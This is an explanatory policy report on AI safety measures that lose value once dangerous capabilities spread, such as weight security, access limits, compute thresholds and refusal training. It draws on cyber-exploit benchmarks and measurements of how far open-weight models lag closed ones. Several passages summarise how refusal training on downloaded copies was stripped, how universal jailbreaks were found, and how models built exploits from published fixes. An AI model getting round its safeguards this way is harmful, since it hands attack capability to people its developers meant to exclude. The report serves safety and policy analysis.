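# AI safety measures that lose their value once dangerous capabilities spread

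## What does it mean for a safety measure to expire?

AI safety measures are steps that developers, governments and others take to reduce the harm AI systems can do. They include locks on a company's servers, limits on who may buy advanced chips, filters on a chatbot's answers, stockpiles of protective masks, and laws on who pays for damage. Some work by keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. These are expiring measures, which give little or no protection against a capability after diffusion, its spread from the first developer to many other actors. Durable measures still reduce harm after diffusion.

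Dangerous capabilities often spread as a file containing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, while an open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download.

### From one company's servers to a free download

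During 2026, the ability to find and exploit software flaws spread from closed models to downloadable ones. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want, such as handing over files. In April the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, though this is Anthropic's account of its own product. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of launch partners and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* (on his blog, thezvi), over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had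 a comparable tool, and Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found.

At that point, many protections were available. A developer in Anthropic's position can choose its customers, monitor what they ask for, run classifiers (automatic filters that catch dangerous requests and answers), train the model to refuse such requests, ban a user, or withdraw the model. Nearly all of these protections depend on the model running only where the developer can control access to it, which is why the security of the weights matters so much.

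Part of the capability had already spread, though. In April the security company AISLE showed eight other models, some of them small and freely downloadable, code from Anthropic's published examples. All eight spotted a memory bug that Anthropic had used as a showcase, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. AISLE had given the models the relevant code, which is harder to find in a whole operating system. Still, by July the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was beating Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common class of flaw in a test run by the company Semgrep. Semgrep's Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a verified exploit. So by then the limits on Mythos Preview did little to keep attackers from detecting some kinds of flaws,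 but still did a good deal to keep them from building exploits.

The same article reports that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 had outperformed Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-building, and that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest functions for users it had approved. This weakened the first protection, because Anthropic could no longer decide alone who got the capability, and an attacker turned away by one company could try the other.

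In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company planned to give the model to a few launch partners first, release it publicly about two weeks later after security assessments, and limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. During those weeks the familiar protections still worked, with a third company now applying them.

Most of a developer's safety measures stop working on a model once people download it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these measures. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to copies on private machines, and it cannot recall the copies either. Z.ai's user verification, for example, does not apply to someone who runs the model at home. The copies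 keep their training to refuse, but this can be undone. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals while it could still do most of its normal tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already said in July, when discussing GLM-5.2, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts.

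The release also made the safeguards on Mythos Preview less valuable, although Anthropic still kept the model's weights secret and limited access to a few customers. On the exploit-building test that Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Open-weight parity is the date on which a downloadable model matches a given closed model on a particular capability, and on this test GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview. An attacker has little reason to get past Anthropic's controls when a similar capability is free to download.

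One test cannot settle the date, and Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with Z.ai. Outside evidence is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested, but failed against Google's Chrome on a similar budget. Publishing a fix therefore also helps attackers, who can see where the flaw is before users have the update. People also dispute whether wide access to such a model has led to much harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points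 out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

### Why some measures depend on scarcity

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to predict which measures are likely to expire. It describes the path to harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. The paper calls measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying". It calls measures that act later in the chain "adaptation", which it defines as reducing the expected damage from a given level of diffusion. For example, if a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can train people to recognise them and let only a few employees open sensitive files. Both measures help regardless of which model wrote the emails or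 how many people have it.

Capability-modifying measures become less effective as the number of capable developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a rule triggered by a fixed level of AI capability would apply to ever smaller actors, and perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

The chain does not sort measures perfectly. Project Glasswing falls on the defensive side, and the flaws its partners have repaired stay repaired. But much of the project's value came from repairing flaws before attackers found them, and that part of its value expired once attackers could download GLM-5.3.

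### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a measure expires also depends on what it is for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time, whatever they can do. One example is tracking how fast the field is advancing or which countries can build the largest systems. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Frontier systems cost more every year, while a fixed level of ability costs less because others learn to reproduce it with fewer resources.

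Toner illustrates the second case with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which building a small bomb takes less and less uranium and enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and a few advanced plants. Later they would have to watch far more people and places, and eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Real bomb-making did not develop this way, so the long record of nuclear controls is a poor guide to controls on a fixed level of AI ability.

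Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the same idea a simple mathematical form. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power for training, *p* the performance of the resulting model, and *f* the function that converts one into the other:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise *f* over time. As *f* rises, a fixed capability target (a constant *p*) takes less spending to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Performance also rises for a constant *i*, which they call the performance effect. Frontier systems get more expensive because the leading companies keep raising *i*, even though in this model a developer with a constant budget would keep improving.

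The same measure can therefore be hopeless for one aim but reasonable for another. Toner gives the example of chip export controls, which cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement but may well limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands.

### Four routes of diffusion

- Cheaper training lets developers with smaller budgets build for themselves what only the richest could build before.
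- Open release hands the finished weights to anyone, and Pilz and colleagues call the result "irreversible proliferation".
- Theft or leakage puts the weights in the hands of people the developer did not choose, as happened when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request.
- Published methods, along with leaks, job moves between companies and independent rediscovery, let others repeat an advance without ever seeing the weights.

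A safety measure usually blocks only one route to a dangerous capability. Perfect security at one company doesn't stop a competitor from developing the same capability independently and publishing the weights. New methods can also improve models that are already in circulation. Toner warns that some techniques might suddenly make these models much better at hacking.

### The adaptation buffer and lead time

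Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability is first seen at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She sees two ways to lengthen it. Modest restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time, delay wide availability. Better forecasting and testing help society recognise a coming capability earlier, so that preparation can start sooner.

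The buffer has been short for hacking. AISI, which calls it preparation time, found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The lower figure comes from a large set of narrow tasks and the upper one from a few simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence. AISI tested only cyber skills, so the figures don't measure the buffer in other fields, such as biology.

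The buffer must be compared with a measure's lead time, the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. Suppose a measure takes eighteen months to build and the buffer is six months. If a government decides to adopt the measure when the capability is first seen, the measure will start working a year after the capability becomes widely available. To have it working in time, the government would need to decide a year before anyone sees the capability.

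### Four questions to ask of any measure

A safety measure expires when an event ends its value. Securing a model's weights loses its value when the weights are stolen or an equivalent model becomes freely available, whichever comes first. Filters on a closed model lose theirs when open-weight models match that model's capabilities. If nobody can name such an event, the measure may be durable, or its supporters may not have worked out what it is supposed to prevent.

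It also matters whether a safety measure expires suddenly or gradually. Theft is sudden. Security appears to work until the model is stolen, and the developer may not notice even then. An open release is just as sudden, though it may come with notice, as Z.ai's did. Falling costs have a gradual effect. In the example that Pilz and colleagues construct, large investors reach a capability first, firms with moderate budgets later, and individuals last. Oversight of the big developers covers everyone with the capability at first and a shrinking share afterwards, so it loses value slowly and people can observe the decline.

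A safety measure expires only for a particular capability, and it may regain its value with the next generation of models. The performance effect implies that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to reach new capabilities as well. The safeguards on Mythos Preview now add little protection against exploit-building at the level of GLM-5.3, but the same safeguards on a stronger successor would protect against misuse of any capabilities it has that GLM-5.3 lacks. This renewal is not guaranteed. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits did by the early 2000s, and that near a ceiling the leaders stop pulling ahead and the others catch up. New safeguards on a new model also do nothing about the copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

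The last question is how long the measure takes to build. The word "durable" is misleading here because it describes what a measure is worth after diffusion, not the harm done if it arrives late. Toner's list of uses for the buffer is mostly durable measures that take a long time to build: disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antivirals, and new security practices for the companies that run critical infrastructure. All of them would still help if they arrived late, but people would go without their protection in the meantime. Some are also easier to carry out early. For example, a software maker can use a model that attackers don't yet have to find and fix flaws in its own code. After diffusion, it has to do the same work while attackers search that code too.

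## How fast does a given capability get cheaper to reach?

Even if nobody steals or releases a model's weights, other developers can eventually train a model with the same capabilities. The faster the cost of training falls, the sooner they can afford to do so.

### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the conversion of money into performance into two steps. A developer first spends an amount *i* on computing power, known in the field as compute, and gets a budget of *b* operations. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, sets how many operations the money buys. Training then turns the operations into a model with performance *p*, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, sets how good that model is:

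*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions rise over time, and a rise in either one produces the access effect and the performance effect.

The investment (*i*) needed to reach a given level of performance (*p*) falls, so everyone whose budget lies between the new price and the old one can now reach that level. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, for large budgets as well as small ones, so the biggest investor stays ahead.

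Pilz and colleagues give two examples of the access effect. Training a program to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4x a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3x a year.

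They also distinguish performance from capability. Performance is a measured score, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and it improves smoothly. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write a working program, and it may appear abruptly. This makes it hard to predict how much training a dangerous capability will take, and in practice nobody can start timing its spread until a model has it.

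### A clock for falling costs

Suppose a capability costs *C* to reach when it first appears, and the cost then falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*ᵗ. A developer with budget *B* can afford the capability once that cost has fallen to *B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a capability that costs $500 million at first and a group that can spend $5 million. The cost has to fall 100-fold, and ln(100) is about 4.6. If it falls 3x a year, ln(3) is about 1.1 and the group waits about 4.2 years. The wait is 2.6 years at 6x a year, 1.7 years at 16x and 1.1 years at 60x.

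A mistake about the starting cost changes the wait much less than a mistake about *g* can. If the capability actually cost $250 million, the wait at 3x a year would be less than eight months shorter, but a mistake about *g* can turn four years into one. A group with $50,000 has a hundredth of the money but waits only twice as long, 8.4 years at 3x or 3.3 years at 16x.

### Where the rates come from

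The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known error rates on standard texts. They fitted a formula in which error falls as models and their training data grow, with an extra term for the year of publication. That term measures how much better a model of a given size does because it is newer. They found that the compute needed for a given error rate halved every 8.4 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

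The 6x figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability, the team looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They counted any further improvement in newer frontier models as algorithmic progress. The estimate depended heavily on the family, at 4x a year using Llama 2 and 20x using Llama 3.1.

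Both higher rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher's method is the simplest. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a trend line through those models. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median trend was a 16x fall in compute per year. Averaging the trends with weights he chose for each score gave 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

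The trend lines for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, which a commenter on Scher's full post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the result depended on two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x, though the average fell to 44x, and the commenter withdrew the objection about those models. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggest that the compute needed falls quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to roughly 40x a year, though the estimate is based on only one pair of models.

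### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Scher separates frontier progress, which is how far better methods would push the best models with the same compute, from catch-up progress, which is how much less compute the next developer needs to match an existing model. The next developer knows the goal is possible, may know how others reached it, and can use existing models to produce training data. The post-training methods that the 2024 estimate left out also help.

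Expiring measures depend on the catch-up rate, so 3x a year is probably too low an estimate for this purpose. Scher and his critic agreed on that. But 60x is probably too high, because later developers are more likely to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and the test questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, also need less training for a given score because they do more computing at the time of use. Scher's own forecast was 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 200x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, but warns that the guess changes from day to day. With a working range of 6x to 20x a year, the group with $5 million would wait one and a half to two and a half years.

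The rate also depends on the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured how fast the compute needed to classify images fell at several levels of accuracy. The requirement halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and about every three weeks at 88%. The paper presents this difference as a weakness of measuring the rate of progress at a chosen threshold. The difference may also partly reflect a real pattern, since Scher cites two studies that found prices fell faster at higher levels of capability. If so, new and dangerous capabilities would get cheaper faster than the averages suggest.

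However, some inventions save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9x as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29x as efficient at reaching a harder one. In a smaller set of experiments, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) found that three improvements that work at any size together saved only about 3.5x. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old inventions in ever larger runs. A group with a small budget would benefit less from those inventions, so a given capability would take longer to come within its reach. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI points out that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from its small experiments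 across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

Developers also differ in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. The estimates based on record-setting models describe the most efficient developer in the world, so a criminal group with the same $5 million but ordinary skill would take longer to reach the same capability.

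### Cheaper chips

The rates so far describe how many operations a capability takes, but the price of each operation also falls. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in the price-performance of AI chips about every two years, or 1.4x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5x, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 1.3x. The two savings multiply, so 3x a year from algorithms and 1.4x from hardware make the dollar cost of a given capability fall 4.2x a year.

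| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years from $500 million to $5 million | Years with 1.4x cheaper hardware as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Falling chip prices shorten the slowest estimate of how long a given capability takes to get cheaper by a full year, but hardly change the fastest. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress is much larger than the effect of chip prices.

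### Training a model and running it

A model is trained once, but running it costs money with every use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, and may then run on a single cluster of a few GPUs. The timeline above therefore applies only to people who must train their own model. Anyone who obtains the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model.

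The cost of running models is also falling, but the rate depends on the measure. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Scher found that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell about 37x a year at the median, but reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. He cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who accounted for the number of tokens used and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell only 5x to 10x a year. After excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they found a rate of about 3x. The price of finishing a task can even rise in some cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B took far less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B and had about the same price per token, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer.

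For misuse, the price per completed task is the better measure, and it may already be too low to deter anyone. Scher mentions a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. His critic replied that running costs still matter for the hardest tasks models can do. Barnett also allows that if a model is dangerous only when run with a very large amount of computing, using it that way may require a cluster big enough for a government to monitor.

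### Distillation

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The developer of the new model gets much of what the older one learned without paying for the original training, so followers can catch up sooner. Distillation helps the leader much less, because a developer can't distil a capability that no existing model has.

Few public figures show how much distillation reduces costs. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for the $500 million model, a follower would initially need $15 million, and the group with $5 million would wait one year instead of 4.2 if costs fell 3x a year. That ratio is not a reliable guide to today's models, which are far larger and do far more than DistilBERT's teacher did. The effect of distillation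 also shouldn't be added to the 16x and 60x rates, which already include it because Scher kept distilled models in his data. The Rosetta Stone study excluded models its team knew to be distilled. According to Scher, its results were similar with those models included, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

A company can make distillation harder by restricting who uses its model and how much. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Restricting access is one of the few ways a developer can delay others from reaching the same capabilities, and it works only while the model stays closed.

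### Do cheap models catch up with the best ones?

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the leaders keep moving ahead while old capabilities spread. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, disputes that such a lead will last (summarised in the research brief *AI*, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). The paper compares a leader whose training budget grows 3.6x a year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The leader's advantage grows at first, then shrinks until it almost disappears.

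This happens because of diminishing returns. In the usual formulas, a model's prediction error *L* depends on its effective compute *C* (here the operations used, adjusted for better algorithms) roughly as

*L* = *E* + *a*/*C*ᵅ

where *E* is an error that no amount of training removes, and *a* and α are positive constants. As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. The leader's *C* grows faster than the meek developer's, so the ratio between them keeps widening. But both second terms are heading for zero, and the gap between two quantities that both approach zero must close in the end.

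Thompson also produced the strongest evidence for the opposite view. With Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni, he found that training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions. Between the first and last periods in their data, which end in March 2025, the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. That increase alone could explain the whole improvement in the top score, as leaders stayed ahead by spending more on compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5x a year. Shared progress in algorithms also favours the leaders if the biggest inventions work best at large scale.

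The two findings are compatible, because one forecasts long-run prediction error and the other describes past test scores. They differ on whether a tiny difference in error can separate a model that can do something dangerous from one that cannot. If capabilities appear abruptly, as Pilz and colleagues think they may, a tiny difference can do so. The MIT researchers say their model may fail for AI trained on synthetic data, which could learn skills that no human text contains, and for contests in which a slight advantage decides the winner. They also note that test scores can converge because no model can score above 100%. So far the evidence that leaders keep a lead is better than the evidence that they will lose it, though the lead depends on their spending continuing to grow.

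Under either outcome, a control on a fixed capability loses its value as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for one modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers. If the meek-models argument is right and cheap models nearly match the best ones, renewing safeguards with each new generation will also achieve little, because a new closed model will offer very little that people cannot already get elsewhere.

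### Controls that depend on the cost of training

The rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls determines how long rules can identify dangerous models by their training compute. The best-known rule of this kind is a compute threshold, which forbids training runs above a certain number of operations or imposes duties on them. Barnett explains that such a threshold protects people only if dangerous models need large clusters that the authorities can watch, and models below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions by reducing the compute that a dangerous model requires.

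Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and a government sets its threshold at that level. Two years later, the same capability takes about 10²⁵ operations if the requirement falls 3x a year, and about 4 × 10²³ if it falls 16x a year. The threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep covering the models it was meant for, which means it will also cover the ever smaller developers that Bernardi and colleagues warned about. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer working under chip export controls, shows how easily a fixed threshold can miss a strong model. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

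Licensing based on training cost loses its value even faster, because chips also get cheaper. If training runs above $100 million require a licence, a developer could reach the capability of a $100 million run two years later for about $5.7 million at the slower rate, or about $200,000 at the faster one.

Monitoring large clusters gradually becomes less effective as it becomes possible to train a dangerous model on a smaller cluster, or on several small clusters that share the work over the internet. Authorities can lower the size at which monitoring begins, or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, but Barnett expects tracking to become harder and more intrusive as the permitted size falls. If a single consumer GPU could train such a model, he thinks compute-based control would probably be infeasible. He argues that a regime meant to last more than a few months would also need to restrict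 research that makes training more efficient, because that research reduces the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Such limits would be hard to verify, and he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

All three controls hold up better when they target frontier systems. A government monitoring whoever is training the most capable systems can raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow, and can focus on a few very large clusters. Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the biggest spenders because new dangers will probably appear among them first. They add that this addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

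## When do safeguards on closed models stop protecting anyone?

Most people who want a dangerous capability will use an existing model rather than train their own, however cheap training becomes. If that model's safeguards block them, whether they still get the capability depends on what else they can access.

### What a developer can do while a model stays closed

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) refers to a developer's safeguards as either model-level or system-level. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, while system-level safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. The two are separate enough that CAISI could test versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards.

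| Safeguard | What the developer does | What happens on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | It comes with the weights, but people can undo it |
| Classifiers | Runs filters on requests and answers | None, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Monitoring | Watches accounts for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks | Verifies customers before opening sensitive functions | No effect |
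| Bans | Closes the accounts of people who misuse the model | No effect |
| Repairs | Updates the safeguards when someone gets round them | Only people who want the update install it |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of service | The copies keep working |

Only refusal training is a model-level safeguard, and so it is the only one that travels with the weights.

Safeguards on closed models also fail, so it matters that their developers can repair them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can patch their models once they know about the jailbreaks. People who run a downloaded model can put filters back, and the French company Mistral publishes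 a small classifier, Shieldstral, that they could use. A hospital might well install it, but an attacker has no reason to.

### A refusal and its substitute

A refusal prevents harm only while the refused user has no equally good substitute. Let *p* be an attacker's chance of success with the closed model's full help, and *q* the chance with the best alternative, which may be another model or the attacker's own skill. Safeguards that never fail reduce the chance of success by

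*p* − *q*

and this difference shrinks as the alternatives improve, even if the safeguards themselves stay perfect.

ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives a rough measure of how the gap between closed and open-weight models changed during 2026. Models score higher for building more powerful exploits. In July, CAISI measured 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. A user who was refused by Anthropic and switched to GLM-5.2 was therefore using a model that scored about 36 points lower. By November, open-weight models had closed that gap. Results from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, give 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 74.7% for Moonshot's own open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI and Moonshot may have run the test differently,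 so a difference of a few points means little. In the same results, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scores 100%, so Astra's safeguards still restrict access to capabilities about 25 points beyond those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An attacker with a weaker substitute model can make up some of the difference by running it many times at low cost. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had a 1 in 50 chance of success and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. Repeated failures on a real network may also alert a defender, and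 AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

A substitute must also comply with harmful requests, and open-weight models often do, even with their refusal training intact. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it.

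Not everyone can run a comparable open model as soon as it is released, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and IT之家 notes that a home computer with one consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running them. A criminal group with money can rent servers, but someone with less money or skill may have to use a hosting company, which can monitor and ban users much as a closed developer does. For that person, a better estimate of when safeguards on closed models stop protecting anyone is the date a comparable model can run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that this happens within a year of a capability first appearing at the frontier.

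### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted a closed model as clearly better if the open-weight model beat it in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

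Open-weight models lag behind closed models by an average of four months under a lenient rule that doesn't require them to score higher outright, and by six months under a rule that does. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A technically trained non-expert could solve the easiest 18 of AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks, while the hardest eight require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

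AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

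CAISI places models on a common scale based on which tasks they solve and how hard those tasks are, then finds the older model closest to the new one. Lyptus Research compared models on 291 offensive cyber tasks, in a study that The Decoder covered. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Raschka (2026) made the most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by counting the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

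| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | April 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
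| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

Much of the variation in estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may come from which questions the testers used. One analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several of these scores, in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched them 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

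The likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests and the questions leak, which may also exaggerate the estimates of catch-up progress. Epoch AI warns that its own figure may be too low for this reason, and it may also be too low because closed developers do not always release their best models. CAISI's software engineering results are consistent with tuning and leaks. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on a public benchmark and by about 36 on one that CAISI had kept private. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 and 19 points respectively. The two benchmarks test different skills, though, so leaked questions may not explain the whole difference. Private tests can also understate the abilities of Chinese models, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

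For safeguards, the private figures are probably the better guide to general ability, because an attacker's task is not in any public test. But an attacker needs only one skill, and the lag in that skill can differ from the average. GLM-5.3 took only about four months to match Mythos Preview on one exploit-building test, a shorter lag than on Barry's broader index. Lags also differ between skills in ordinary fields. Open-weight models were about seven months behind when Epoch AI tested reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

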